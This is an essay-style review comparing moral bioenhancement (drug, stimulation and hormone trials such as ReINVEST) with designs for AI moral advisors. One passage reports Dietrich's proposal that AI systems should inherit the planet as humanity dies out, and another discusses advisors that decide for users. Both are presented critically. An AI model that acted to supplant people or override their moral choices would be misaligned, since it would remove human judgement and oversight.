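# Artificial moral advisors and moral bioenhancement compared

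## What moral enhancement is and where conduct goes wrong

Moral enhancement is any deliberate intervention meant to improve a person's moral motives, judgement or conduct. Parents and teachers have always attempted it, but applied ethicists use the term when debating newer methods. Moral bioenhancement acts on the body or the brain, for example with drugs, brain stimulation or genetic change. An artificial moral advisor is an AI system that helps a person decide what is right, either by recommending an answer or by questioning the person's reasons. Philosophers have argued about moral bioenhancement since 2008 and about AI advisors since 2015. Many people now use general-purpose chatbots in a roughly similar way, asking them for help with personal and moral decisions.

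According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), writers usually reserve the word "enhancement" for biomedical interventions that go beyond what health requires. By that definition, a conversation doesn't count as enhancement, and neither does a drug that gives a violent patient ordinary self-control, which is treatment. Comparing drugs with advisors requires a broader definition. It is also better not to draw a line between treatment and enhancement, because, as Raus, Focquaert and colleagues point out in *On defining moral enhancement* (2014), nobody can define a "normal" level of moral functioning without already taking a moral position.

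### Capacities, motives and behaviour

Some interventions aim at the capacities a person uses to think about right and wrong, such as a course that teaches nurses to recognise when a patient has not really consented. Others aim at motives, the mental states that move a person to act unless other motives oppose them. Douglas (2008) bases his account in *Moral Enhancement* on motives. He says that a person morally enhances herself if she alters herself in a way that gives reasonable grounds to expect that her future motives, taken together, will be better than they would otherwise have been. One of his examples is a treatment that weakens a strong aversion to some racial group. He does not claim that a person enhanced in this way will necessarily act better.

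An intervention can also change behaviour alone. Raus and colleagues imagine a prisoner, Jack, who has sexually abused a child and, after a great deal of therapy, still fails to see what was wrong with it. Surgeons sedate him against his will and implant a chip that will stop him from doing it again. The chip makes children safer but doesn't change Jack's view of what he did.

The chip is a moral enhancement if better behaviour is enough to qualify. John Harris, a bioethicist and a leading critic of moral bioenhancement, does not call it one, because for him the term means "enhancing our ability to think ethically". That kind of definition also has an odd result, since a woman whose moral thinking improved greatly would count as enhanced even if she treated people exactly as before. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) traces part of his long quarrel with Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu,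 the best-known advocates of moral bioenhancement, to the difference between making morality better and making people more motivated to be moral. Stronger motivation is not obviously an improvement in someone who has bad moral beliefs.

Definitions also differ over whether failed attempts count as moral enhancement. Harris defines it by its effects. Raus and colleagues observe that a definition which admits only successes rules out harmful or useless moral enhancement by stipulation, so the worry about such interventions disappears. If moral enhancement is defined by its aims, the worry remains, because an attempt can fail. One then has to ask whether the attempt changed a person's moral judgement, meaning her view of what is right or wrong in a case, or her conduct, meaning what she does, especially when doing right requires a sacrifice.

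### From situation to act

People can judge correctly what is right and still not do it, because moral action requires more than judgement. The psychologist James Rest set out the standard account in 1983. In his model, a person acts morally only if she notices that something moral is at stake, judges what is right, wants to do it more than she wants the alternatives, and then does it. Educators have used the model ever since to decide which skills to teach, as *Assessing Ethical Skills* (2021) recounts.

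Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on charitable giving in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 in real money and decided how much of the prize they would keep and how much would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity.

Outside the laboratory, the winner may never see her prize as a moral matter. She may think only about replacing her old washing machine. *Why Are General Moral Values Poor Predictors of Concrete Moral Behavior* (van den Berg, Kroesen and Chorus, 2022) describes several reasons people miss what is at stake. Situations are ambiguous, people overlook the effects of habits they no longer think about, and some see the facts but assign the responsibility to somebody else. The winner could reason that malaria is a problem for governments and billionaires rather than for her.

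Even if the winner does notice, she can still judge badly, through ignorance or bias. *Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) gives two examples of donors who do so. One gives to a charity without knowing how it uses the money, and the other picks a charity in her own country because its cause moves her, although the money would do more elsewhere. Self-interest can also affect her judgement. Maier and colleagues cite earlier research in which people chose between definitions of fairness in a self-serving way. The winner could likewise choose a definition that suits her, on the grounds that she bought the ticket, earns less than her friends, or gave at Christmas.

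Even if she sincerely concludes that she ought to give half, she may not want to, because that judgement has to compete with everything else she would like to do with £48.50. Van den Berg and colleagues cite research in which the presence of peers, or being in a hurry, strongly affected whether people stuck to their values. If her friends would think the gift absurd, that alone may stop her from giving it.

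A person may also fully intend to give to charity but fail to do it. She puts it off until pay day, the charity's website rejects her card, and by the end of the month she has spent the money on things she cannot remember buying. Landes and colleagues describe a similar donor, who knows that she should give away her surplus but keeps spending it on frivolous things. It is hard to tell from the outside whether she didn't want to give enough or lacked the self-control. The difference matters to anyone hoping to help her, because a remedy for weak concern would not stop her procrastinating.

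In the laboratory version of the choice, the researchers raised the subject of giving with every participant, so nobody could overlook it. They also promised to split the prize themselves if the participant won, so nobody could mean to give and then forget. That left mostly judging and wanting as places where conduct could go wrong.

Van den Berg and colleagues looked at earlier studies of how general moral values, such as care or fairness, relate to particular kinds of moral behaviour. The significant correlations were no higher than 0.2 to 0.3, so the values explained at most about 4 to 9% of the variation in what people did. Their own Dutch surveys on volunteering, informal care, compliance with Covid-19 rules and eating meat gave similar results, and values specific to the behaviour predicted it somewhat better than general ones. These figures do not show that people ignore their own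 moral verdicts, because a questionnaire about fairness in general does not measure anyone's verdict on a particular case. Much of the gap between values and conduct may arise before people reach a verdict, when a value that somebody holds never comes to mind.

Research on student cheating examines the gap between judgment and conduct more directly. *Bridging the Divide* found no significant direct path in its statistical model from judging cheating wrong to not cheating. Moral disengagement, the habit of excusing oneself, came between the two. Students could think that cheating was wrong and accept that they were responsible, yet still tell themselves that it was not their fault, and cheat. The researchers arrived at this sequence by modifying an initial model that the data only partly supported, so this mechanism is plausible but not confirmed.

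The four steps also don't always happen separately or in order. People can notice and judge at the same time, and van den Berg and colleagues stress that later steps can influence earlier ones. A winner who has already decided to keep the money may look for a moral view that permits it, and any helper good at supplying reasons can then supply reasons for keeping it.

### Where the two routes act, and what they have to beat

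Bioenhancement and AI advisors mostly work at different points on this chain. Advocates of bioenhancement mainly target wanting and self-control. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that a good person must not only know what is good but also be motivated strongly enough to overcome selfishness, favouritism and hostility to strangers. They take altruism and a sense of justice to be the central moral dispositions, and hold that both have a biological basis that medicine could in principle affect. If such a drug worked, it might make the winner care more about a distant child's illness or make her less likely to spend the prize on impulse, but it would not teach her anything about malaria.

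An advisor would mainly help with noticing and judging. According to Landes and colleagues, it could gather relevant information that people miss, show users their own biases and patterns of behaviour, and suggest perspectives they had not considered. It could tell the winner what the charity does with its money and ask why her friends' incomes are relevant.

The division is rough. Douglas argues that an aversion to a racial group can distort the weighing of people's claims as well as block sympathy, so a drug that reduced the aversion might improve judgement too. Landes and colleagues think that an advisor that leads users to see moral reasons for themselves could also change what they want, and even a reminder on pay day would act on the last step. Still, the division is useful because the comparison depends largely on what causes most wrongdoing, which is an empirical question. If most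 of it comes from people who know better, even good advice will do little about it. If most of it comes from people who did not notice or did not think, stronger motives may only make them pursue their mistakes more energetically.

Both technologies also have older alternatives. *AI-Aided Moral Enhancement* (Berber, 2025) lists the traditional means as education, socialisation, and social and legal norms. Upbringing can affect the whole chain, from what a child notices to whether she keeps her promises. Schooling helps most with noticing and judging. Law mainly affects conduct, and Landes and colleagues caution that punishments and rewards do not always change a person's motives. Upbringing, schooling and law already influence nearly everyone, so a drug or an advisor has to add something to their effects.

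How high that bar is depends on how well the old means have worked. Persson and Savulescu argue that moral improvement since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates has been small compared with the growth of technology. Harris is more optimistic. He thinks education and similar means can defeat racism, which in his view now affects only a minority of the world's population in a virulent form. Persson and Savulescu reply that in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, hatreds that had seemed to be under control broke out in mass killing. Yet they also quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's estimate that the wars of the twentieth century would have caused two billion deaths, instead of 100 million, if they had killed the same share of people as the wars of a typical tribal society. This supports Harris's side, since it is a very large improvement made without bioenhancement, but we can't tell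 from the estimate how much came from better people and how much from better institutions.

### How the debate began

Two papers in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, written for quite different purposes, started the modern argument in 2008. Douglas wanted a counter-example to critics' frequent complaint that biomedical enhancement would benefit the enhanced at other people's expense, as when a cleverer applicant takes a job from someone else. That complaint looks weak if the enhancement consists of better motives, since other people generally gain from those. He concluded that it would sometimes be permissible for a person to choose such a change freely.

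Persson and Savulescu went much further, arguing that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement. Human moral psychology, they argued, suits small groups with simple tools, while science now puts the means of mass killing within reach of small groups and even individuals. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* summarises their view that people care far more about the near future, and about those close to them, than about distant strangers and large populations. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2011) called their pessimism about cognitive enhancement close to paranoia and argued that moral enhancement must consist largely of improving people's ability to think. Persson and Savulescu conceded in reply that the biological techniques were not imminent.

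AI entered the debate in 2015, when Savulescu, one of the main advocates of moral bioenhancement, and Hannah Maslen proposed using it for moral enhancement. Further designs followed from 2018, and Berber notes that some of their inventors recommend AI over bioenhancement, which is more invasive. Berber also calls all of the proposals speculative. In 2025 Berber knew of no tool developed specifically for moral enhancement, and the chatbots that people do consult serve many other purposes.

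### What "better" can mean

The example of the winner has so far assumed a right answer, but moral views disagree about what it is. On one view she should give away nearly everything, because the money will do far more for a child at risk of malaria than for her. On another she may keep it all, and on a third her own family comes first. Philosophers also disagree about which motives are best. Some rank correct reasoning highest, Douglas notes, and others sympathy, and the right motive may depend on the role, since a certain sort of legal reasoning suits a judge and love suits a parent. Having more of a good trait can also be worse than having less. *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers* (Streicher, Register and colleagues, 2025) describes a person whose misplaced empathy for an abuser keeps her from dealing properly with the abuse, and another who is too unaggressive to defend a victim from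 an attacker.

*Moral enhancement*, an encyclopaedia entry by Forsberg and Douglas, describes two ways to proceed without settling all this. The philosopher David DeGrazia looks for points on which all reasonable moral views overlap, and suggests that sadism, prejudice against outsiders, impulsivity, weakness of will and an inability to face unpleasant facts are defects on any such view. G. Owen Schaefer and Savulescu would improve the process of moral thinking, by strengthening such things as logic, knowledge of the facts, openness and empathy, and leave its conclusions open. Neither proposal fully succeeds. Forsberg and Douglas observe that there is much less agreement about the treatment of animals or the claims of future generations, and empathy, which Schaefer and Savulescu would strengthen, can mislead.

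A more modest standard is the person's own considered judgement. If the winner thinks it over, concludes that she ought to give £40 and gives £40, then wanting and doing have worked. This standard is useful because nobody else has to judge the case, but a determined fanatic would also meet it, so it has to be used together with the short list of defects that nearly everyone recognises.

The remaining measure, and the easiest for experimenters, is the amount of money given. Landes and colleagues follow Persson and Savulescu in claiming that a greater willingness to sacrifice one's own interests for others is an improvement on any account of morality. This is too strong as a general claim, since a parent who gives away the rent money has not become a better person. But when people are giving from a £97 windfall, the amount they give is a reasonable rough indicator of moral improvement, provided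 that nobody assumes each extra pound reflects an equal gain in virtue.

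## Moral bioenhancement: the case for it and what trials show

Philosophers were arguing for moral bioenhancement years before anyone published a large trial of a drug that might count as a moral enhancer. The two best-known arguments imply very different standards for such a drug. If it slightly improved a few hundred violent men, it would succeed by Thomas Douglas's standard, but it would barely reduce the danger of mass killing that worries Persson and Savulescu.

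### Douglas's argument

Douglas bases his case on what he calls counter-moral emotions, which are bad motives on any plausible moral theory or interfere with good motives, whatever those turn out to be. His examples are racial aversion and the impulse to violent aggression. He admits that this impulse is sometimes appropriate, as when a bystander sees one stranger attack another. But in someone who has merely taken offence, it is usually a bad motive, and it also makes it harder to think clearly or feel sympathy. Because Douglas only wants to reduce such emotions, he doesn't have to say whether the best motive is sympathy or correct reasoning.

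He then imagines a man called Smith and makes five assumptions about him:

1. Smith can take a pill, or something like it, after which he can reasonably expect to have better motives, taken together, than he would otherwise have had.
2. Without the pill he can expect to have some motives that are bad, and not merely less good than they could be.
3. The pill works by weakening one or more of his emotions.
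4. It has no side effects.
5. Smith is free to refuse it, and if he takes it he does so for the best possible reasons.

Douglas argues that Smith has a moral reason to take the pill by comparing him with Jones, who is in the same position except that she can weaken her bad emotions through reflection and effort. Most people would agree that Jones has some reason to do this. Whatever explains her reason, whether the value of better motives or the concern for others that her effort expresses, seems to apply to Smith too.

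Smith might still have stronger reasons to refuse. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects that enhancement expresses unwillingness to accept what one has been given, but surely nobody should accept bad motives in himself. Others object that a pill is unnatural. Douglas answers that if this means unfamiliar, it matters only because unfamiliarity makes the effects harder to predict. If it means artificial, the objection also counts against education and medicine. Smith might lose traits central to his personality, but he has reason to keep them only if they have some value. Douglas also answers the worries that other people would take advantage of Smith and that he would lose a valuable freedom to act badly. Harris later made this loss of freedom central to his own case.

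The argument is strong, partly because it assumes so much. No real drug meets the fourth assumption, and few people do anything for the best possible reasons. Douglas concludes only that it would sometimes be permissible for a person to improve his motives by biomedical means. One good example would be enough to show this, such as a tablet that made a violent man less likely to hit people. Douglas does not conclude that anyone may develop such drugs or that governments should allow them, since people might use the same technology to make themselves more selfish.

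### The argument from mass harm

Persson and Savulescu begin by claiming that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. They point out that most of their readers could kill several people on any day by driving a car into a crowd. Very few will ever have the chance to save that many at once, because that requires an emergency and being in the right place to stop it. Harris finds the claim absurd and cites vaccination, which has saved enormous numbers of lives. Persson and Savulescu reply that a worldwide programme took about ten years to eradicate smallpox, which killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, whereas people who released the virus in every major airport could kill at least as many much faster.

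They add that a killer takes away the victim's whole future, while a rescuer can't claim credit for the whole future of the person saved, because a long life depends on countless other conditions. The rest of the argument holds without this point about credit, since it is enough that one person can quickly destroy what many people took years to build.

The next step in the argument is that science keeps giving more people the means of mass killing. In the middle of the twentieth century, a few states gained the power to destroy the world with nuclear weapons. Persson and Savulescu expect many more people, perhaps millions, to gain such power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Perhaps only a tiny fraction of humanity would want to use it, but they say, in a passage Harris quotes in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, that a population as large as the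 Earth's is bound to include some such people. The worst thing these people could do is make worthwhile life on this planet impossible for ever, which Persson and Savulescu call Ultimate Harm. No good deed could do as much good as this would do harm, since nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will last for ever.

In the last step of their argument, Persson and Savulescu cite similarities between identical twins as evidence that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. They think moral education works too slowly to avert the danger, so they conclude that researchers should urgently look for biomedical ways to strengthen both traits. This is the weakest part of the argument, because evidence that a trait is partly inherited doesn't show which drug would improve it, or whether any drug could.

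Another difficulty is that making most people kinder gives little protection against a terrorist with a virus unless the terrorist also takes the treatment, and terrorists are very unlikely to volunteer. A modest increase in concern for strangers could matter a great deal for climate change and global poverty, because very large numbers of people each contribute a little to them. Even then, people would have to want the treatment. Douglas's reply to Harris, *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, cites a survey that asked people which of nineteen traits they would be willing to enhance. They were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

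The philosophers Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan dispute the account of evolved morality. They compare hostility to outsiders with the armour that some water fleas grow only if they detect traces of a predator. On this view, people who grow up safe from disease, scarcity and ethnic conflict tend to become more inclusive without any medicine. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, answer that threats from outsiders can't explain why people care more about their own children than about strangers, or more about one identifiable victim than about a statistic. This is a good answer, but they also concede a lot. They call their proposal cautious, describe biomedical means as likely to be one indispensable tool among others, and accept that no biomedical intervention exists for many of these traits. Their argument therefore supports research, but there are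 not yet many treatments it could justify.

### Whether bioenhancement would recreate the danger

Neira Castro (2024), in *De la biomejora moral a la IA para la mejora moral* ("From moral bio-enhancement to AI for moral enhancement"), argues that Persson and Savulescu's premises undermine their conclusion. If humans are morally unfit to handle powerful technology, and harming people is easier than benefiting them, then humans are also unfit to handle a technology for altering human motives. Neira Castro calls this the paradox of bioenhancement.

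The paper describes several ways this could happen. A treatment meant to eliminate the threat from a tiny minority has to reach much of the world's population, so a harmful mistake would affect a huge number of people. Longer testing would make a mistake less likely, but might take more time than the original danger allows. Authoritarian governments could use the same drugs to make citizens docile. Even the intended use could backfire. Neira Castro borrows an example from Phil Torres, a writer on existential risk, in which people who believe that the best way to end suffering is to end humanity would become more dangerous if their moral motivation were stronger.

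Neira Castro's most specific worry concerns genetic engineering. Creating morally improved people would first require much cheaper and easier gene editing, which would also help people build viruses, and the viruses would probably come first. Mark Walker, who defends genetic enhancement, replies that weapons capable of ending civilisation already exist. Neira Castro convincingly answers that it matters how many people can get hold of such weapons, and that at present mostly states and large military organisations can.

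The paradox does not count equally against every biomedical method. An ordinary antidepressant does not help someone build a weapon, and a patient can stop taking it. The objection is strongest against irreversible changes, which are also a problem because values change. Neira Castro quotes the philosopher Jonathan Glover, who recalls John Mackie saying that Victorians with genetic engineering might have designed their children to be patriotic and pious. The paradox may also be too broad an objection, since it would count against almost any powerful new technology. Neira Castro concedes in a note that advanced AI could lead to it as well, though he expects software to be easier to correct.

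The only kind of bioenhancement that the objection doesn't rule out is the voluntary use of well-tested drugs that people can stop taking. This is still a serious problem for Persson and Savulescu, because that kind is the least likely to stop a terrorist.

### Sertraline in violent men

ReINVEST, an Australian trial of the common antidepressant sertraline, comes closest to testing Douglas's example. Sertraline increases the serotonin available in the brain. Earlier studies had linked low levels of a serotonin breakdown product to impulsiveness and aggression, so researchers suspected that raising serotonin might reduce impulsive violence. In a small pilot without a placebo group, men who took sertraline for three months became less angry and less assaultive.

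Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues (2025), in *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)*, recruited men in New South Wales who had at least two convictions for violence and scored 70 or more on a standard impulsiveness questionnaire. Every man first took sertraline for four weeks so the researchers could see who tolerated it and was willing to continue. They then randomly assigned 630 men to a year of sertraline or an identical-looking placebo, and neither the men nor the clinicians knew who was taking which. The researchers counted convictions in a state database, so they had results even for men who had lost contact with the trial.

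| Share of men convicted of | Sertraline (319 men) | Placebo (311 men) | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A violent offence within 12 months (primary outcome) | 22.6% | 22.5% | 1.00 (0.75 to 1.34) |
| A domestic violence offence within 12 months (secondary outcome) | 19.1% | 24.8% | 0.77 (0.57 to 1.04) |
| A violent offence within 24 months (later analysis) | 34.5% | 33.4% | 1.03 (0.83 to 1.28) |
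| A domestic violence offence within 24 months (later analysis) | 28.2% | 35.7% | 0.79 (0.63 to 0.99) |

The two groups had nearly identical results on the primary outcome, the main test the researchers had chosen in advance. This does not prove that sertraline has no effect on violence in general, because the confidence interval includes anything from a quarter less violent offending to a third more. Most of the men also stopped taking their tablets. The researchers had planned for almost everyone to continue, but by week 10 only 58% in each group were taking them at least five days a week, and after a year about 25% were. This probably hid part of any effect the drug has. The poor adherence is itself a finding, because a treatment for impulsive men has to be one they will keep taking.

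The domestic violence figures are more encouraging, though the difference at 12 months, a little under six percentage points, could easily be due to chance. The difference at 24 months was 7.5 points and only just reached statistical significance. The researchers added the 24-month analysis after the original plan, and only about one man in nine was still in the trial at that point. The domestic violence category also includes breaches of protective orders and damage to property, and only about half of the offences in it also counted as violent. The reduction was larger, at 30%, among men who took their tablets more regularly, but the difference between them and the less regular men was well within the range of chance. A real effect on domestic violence is plausible, but another trial would have to confirm it.

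Some of the researchers were much more confident when they wrote for the public. Their article *Antidepressant shows surprising impact in reducing domestic violence, major trial finds*, republished by The Independent, calls the reductions significant and the approach "a proven intervention". It also reports that anger fell by 35% and impulsiveness by 20% in the four weeks when everyone took sertraline, and presents this as the drug's direct effect. The randomised comparison is evidence against this. By week 22 the men on placebo had been off sertraline for months, yet their impulsiveness scores had fallen by 18.9 points since before the trial, compared with 17.7 points for the men still taking it. Fewer than half of the men in each group supplied these scores, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the early improvement depended on the drug.

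Both groups may also have benefited from the support they received, which included weekly telephone calls, monthly meetings with mental health nurses, a 24-hour crisis line and referrals for problems such as housing. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared men on placebo with men who had started the four-week introduction but never reached the randomised stage. After adjusting for differences such as previous offences, it estimated that the placebo group committed 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences and 0.19 fewer violent offences per man over a year. This comparison was not randomised, and nearly half of the men who left had lost contact. Men who lose contact within weeks probably differ from men who stay in ways that nobody measured. But if the estimate is even roughly right, regular attention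 from nurses and psychologists may have reduced offending at least as much as the tablets.

### Electrical stimulation and generosity

Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, tested whether increasing the synchrony between two brain regions would make students give more. Earlier work in their laboratory had found that more generous people showed closer synchrony between a frontal region that responds to other people's interests and a parietal region where evidence builds up towards a choice. The researchers passed a weak alternating current through scalp electrodes above both regions, in step, at 72 cycles per second, which is in the gamma range. For comparison, the same participants also received a slower current in the alpha range, at 12 cycles per second, and a sham treatment in which the current came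 on for only two seconds at a time.

Each of the 44 participants made 540 choices between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner, and a random selection of the choices determined real payments. The researchers based their main analysis on the about 312 choices in which one option paid the participant more and the other paid the partner more. Participants chose the more generous option 16% of the time under gamma stimulation, 15% under sham and 14% under alpha.

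Gamma stimulation produced about one more generous choice in every hundred than the sham did, so the researchers' description of altruism as "substantially enhanced" is too strong. They used one-tailed tests, which look only for a change in the predicted direction, and with the more usual two-sided intervals the main effect could just about be zero. They did not record brain activity during the stimulation, so they can't confirm that synchrony increased. Because they changed the type of stimulation every couple of minutes, the experiment also doesn't show whether greater generosity would last after the current stopped. However, the slower current, delivered through the same electrodes at the same strength, had no such effect, which makes distraction or discomfort a less likely explanation.

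The difference was clearest when the participant would get less than the partner under either option. Generous choices then rose from 10% to 12%, although the researchers found no statistically reliable difference between this situation and the one where the participant would get more. Here, being generous meant giving up money so that the partner, who already had more, got even more. The experimenters define that as altruistic, but someone who cares about equality might call it a mistake. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice, which in this case would lead to opposite choices.

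### Oxytocin

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth, breastfeeding and attachment, once looked far more promising than either of these. In the experiment that made it famous, Kosfeld and colleagues gave people a nasal spray of oxytocin and had them play a trust game. One player, the investor, decides how much money to send to a second player. The experimenter triples that amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. Investors who had taken oxytocin sent more, as *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* recounts.

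Other researchers could not reliably repeat this result. According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review counted six failed replications. The original paper's senior author then helped register the plan for a large new study, and in 2020 Declerck and colleagues reported that the simple hypothesis that oxytocin increases trust "can no longer be endorsed". In *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015) used another measure of trust. Participants put confidential information about themselves in an envelope, and the researchers noted how securely they closed it. An earlier study using this measure had found one of the largest known effects of oxytocin on behaviour. Lane and colleagues failed twice to find it, although their samples were too small to rule out a small effect.

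Evidence that oxytocin helps people understand each other is weak too. In one study, 30 people judged emotions from 36 photographs and got about 27 right after oxytocin and 26 without it. A later meta-analysis of several studies found no effect on that test.

Any effect that does exist may also be limited to how people treat their own group. *The Role of Oxytocin and Vasopressin in People with Borderline Personality Disorder* cites a meta-analysis in which oxytocin increased trust in members of a person's own group but not in outsiders. Favouring one's own group is a large part of the problem that Persson and Savulescu describe, and a drug with this effect could make it worse.

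### Blunt tools and modest gains

The neuroethicists Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine are among those who object that such tools are too blunt. Moral situations differ in who the other person is and what that person has done, but a drug acts on the whole brain and turns a trait up or down by roughly the same amount in all of them. Bioethicists sometimes call this approach "dial adjustment", and Streicher and colleagues report that several regard it as a dead end. The right setting also differs between people. Douglas himself notes that more sympathy would not improve someone already overwhelmed by it.

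An imprecise treatment may still be good enough for some people. Streicher and colleagues mention methylphenidate (Ritalin), which could count as a moral enhancer for a person whose poor self-control is likely to hurt somebody. Douglas's definition supports this argument because it compares all of a person's future motives with and without the treatment. For a man with several convictions for assault, losing some aggression can be an improvement overall, even if he might one day need it to defend a stranger. If another trial confirmed the 24-month result for domestic violence, sertraline would be a good example of a treatment that modestly benefits a suitable group with little apparent medical harm, since serious adverse events were no more common on sertraline than on placebo. The argument is much less useful to Persson and Savulescu, who need something that works on ordinary people with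 ordinary faults.

The bioethicist Brian Earp has suggested a different way around the objection: a drug might change how a person responds to moral reasons in general, instead of adjusting one trait. He proposes psychedelics as candidates. Classic psychedelics such as psilocybin stimulate a particular serotonin receptor and temporarily change how parts of the brain communicate, which may help people break rigid habits of thought. Streicher and colleagues list reported effects including patience, compassion and a better perspective on strong emotions.

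This evidence is much weaker than that from the trials of sertraline and stimulation, because none of these reports measures how people treated others afterwards. The flexibility that makes psychedelics attractive may also be a danger. Streicher and colleagues mention growing calls to study whether the drugs make users more suggestible and easier for therapists, healers or charismatic leaders to abuse. If so, the moral effect depends heavily on who is with the user, and the drug alone would not be the moral enhancement.

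### Better motives or only different behaviour

If sertraline does reduce domestic violence, fewer people would get hurt, which is reason enough to want it. But as with the chip in the imaginary prisoner Jack, the men taking it would not necessarily have become morally better.

By Douglas's standard, a man whose impulse to hit somebody weakens has better motives, even if he understands nothing new. ReINVEST provides little evidence of even this change. The men on sertraline did not improve more than the men on placebo on questionnaires about anger, irritability and impulsiveness. But among the minority who answered at week 22, 37% of the men on sertraline said they were using alcohol, compared with 49% on placebo. A man who hits his wife when he is drunk might do it less often simply because he is drunk less often. Butler and colleagues want future research to examine this possibility.

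Hu and colleagues came closer to measuring a motive. They fitted a mathematical model to participants' choices and found that gamma stimulation raised the weight participants gave to the partner's money from 0.13 to 0.15, and did not just make their choices more random. That weight describes the behaviour more exactly, but because they estimated it from the choices themselves, it isn't separate evidence that anyone cared more about the partner.

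Xu (2025), in *神經本質主義與道德生物增強的困境* ("Neuroessentialism and the Dilemma of Moral Bioenhancement"), argues that the nature of human thought and morality makes it impossible to improve morality merely by intervening in the brain. That seems too strong as an answer to Douglas, who claims only that removing an obstacle can help a person use the sympathy and reasoning he already has. Eberl and Ajibola, in *Can We Biotechnologically Construct a Morally Better Human?* (2025), worry about several effects of direct biomedical methods but think some of these methods could help with weakness of will by aligning a person's desires with those he wants to have. A man who is ashamed of his temper and takes a tablet to control it is acting on his own moral judgement, even if he learns nothing from the tablet.

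His reasons for starting may not matter much either. Douglas describes a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by the other protesters and leaves with far less hatred of Jews. His motives have improved, although he went for a terrible reason. Similarly, a man who joined a drug trial to impress a magistrate could come out with better motives.

One man in the ReINVEST trial told the researchers that a driver had jumped out of his car to confront him. He said that at any other time he would have "smashed" the driver, but he told him to go away before somebody called the police. He was proud of himself and certain that the medication was responsible, although the trial was blinded and he may well have been taking the placebo. He may have held back out of new concern for the driver or because he did not want to return to prison, and conviction records would not show which.

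## Artificial moral advisors: the designs and what each asks of the user

Using an artificial moral advisor involves more than swallowing a tablet of sertraline, and the designs differ mainly in how much the user has to do. Berber sorts them into three types. A substitutive system makes the moral decision and leaves the user to carry it out. A value-driven system recommends whatever best fits the values the user has given it. A value-open system asks the user questions and leaves both the values and the decision to them. The lottery winner dividing £97 between herself and the Against Malaria Foundation would have a different task with each type.

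### Systems that decide for the person

The most extreme proposal came from the philosopher Eric Dietrich, who argued in 2001 that machines would become so much better than people at morality that humanity ought to hand the planet over to them and die out. He called these successors "Homo sapiens 2.0". James Gips had earlier proposed ethical robots that would guide or correct people's decisions rather than replace humanity.

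With a system like Gips's, the winner would have almost nothing to do. The system would work out that she should give £60 to the charity, and she would send it without needing to know why it was £60 and not £50. Berber thinks such a system would quickly improve people's conduct if they followed it and it made better moral decisions than they do.

It is hard to see how anyone could check whether it was better. Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, discuss AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought one of its moves was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. The game could show that the experts were wrong because Go has a winner. Nothing similar would show that £60 was the right amount. Volkman and Gabriels conclude that people have to keep doing their own moral thinking, because otherwise nobody could correct the machine's errors.

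Critics also doubt that consistency is always a virtue. When Rosa Parks refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in Alabama in 1955, she broke the law, and her anger at injustice helped make the act possible. A machine that felt no anger and consistently applied the existing rules would have told her to give up the seat. Few people now defend substitutive systems, and Berber notes that many writers treat them as thought experiments.

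### An ideal observer with the user's values

In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) avoid having to check the machine's morality by letting each user decide what counts as moral. They adapt the philosopher Roderick Firth's 1952 theory of what moral statements mean. According to Firth, calling an act right means, roughly, that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. Giubilini and Savulescu keep three of Firth's six conditions for this observer, with small changes, and alter the rest.

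| Firth's condition | What it means | What happens to it in the advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every non-moral fact | The advisor gathers only the facts that the user's values make relevant |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine and use all those facts at once | It handles much more information than a person can, but not everything |
| Disinterested | Does not favour anyone or anything merely for being that particular person or thing | Kept, unless the user instructs the advisor otherwise |
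| Dispassionate | Emotions do not affect its judgement | Kept, although the advisor may say which emotions are appropriate |
| Consistent | Judges the same case in the same way | Kept: the same values, facts and question produce the same advice |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an average human being | The advisor is not a person, so its user supplies this part |

The biggest change is that the advisor's judgements depend on a particular person's principles. Firth's observer judges simply that an act is right, whereas the advisor judges what someone with those principles ought to do. Giubilini and Savulescu make this change for the practical reason that a real program needs criteria for which facts to look for. Firth's observer had to know everything, because Firth could not say which facts are morally relevant without assuming an answer to the question he was trying to settle.

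Users can give an advisor their values in several ways. In Savulescu and Maslen's earlier design, the user ranks a list of values. With Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, she could instead answer questions about what she would think right in various situations, and the advisor would store her answers and derive rules from them. This would suit the many people who have no moral theory. She could also choose a ready-made version, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one, with principles written by experts. This could help someone who wants to be a good Catholic but may not know what that requires her to do with a lottery prize. The experts would also install "moral filters" so that the advisor would never recommend killing or stealing, even in the rare cases where these might be justified.

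Suppose the winner tells the advisor that a child's life matters equally wherever the child lives, but that she has to replace her washing machine. The advisor looks up the charity's results, the price of a washing machine and her bank balance. It then recommends giving £60, with £40 as the next best choice and nothing as the worst. She does some thinking about her values but leaves most of the noticing and judging to the advisor.

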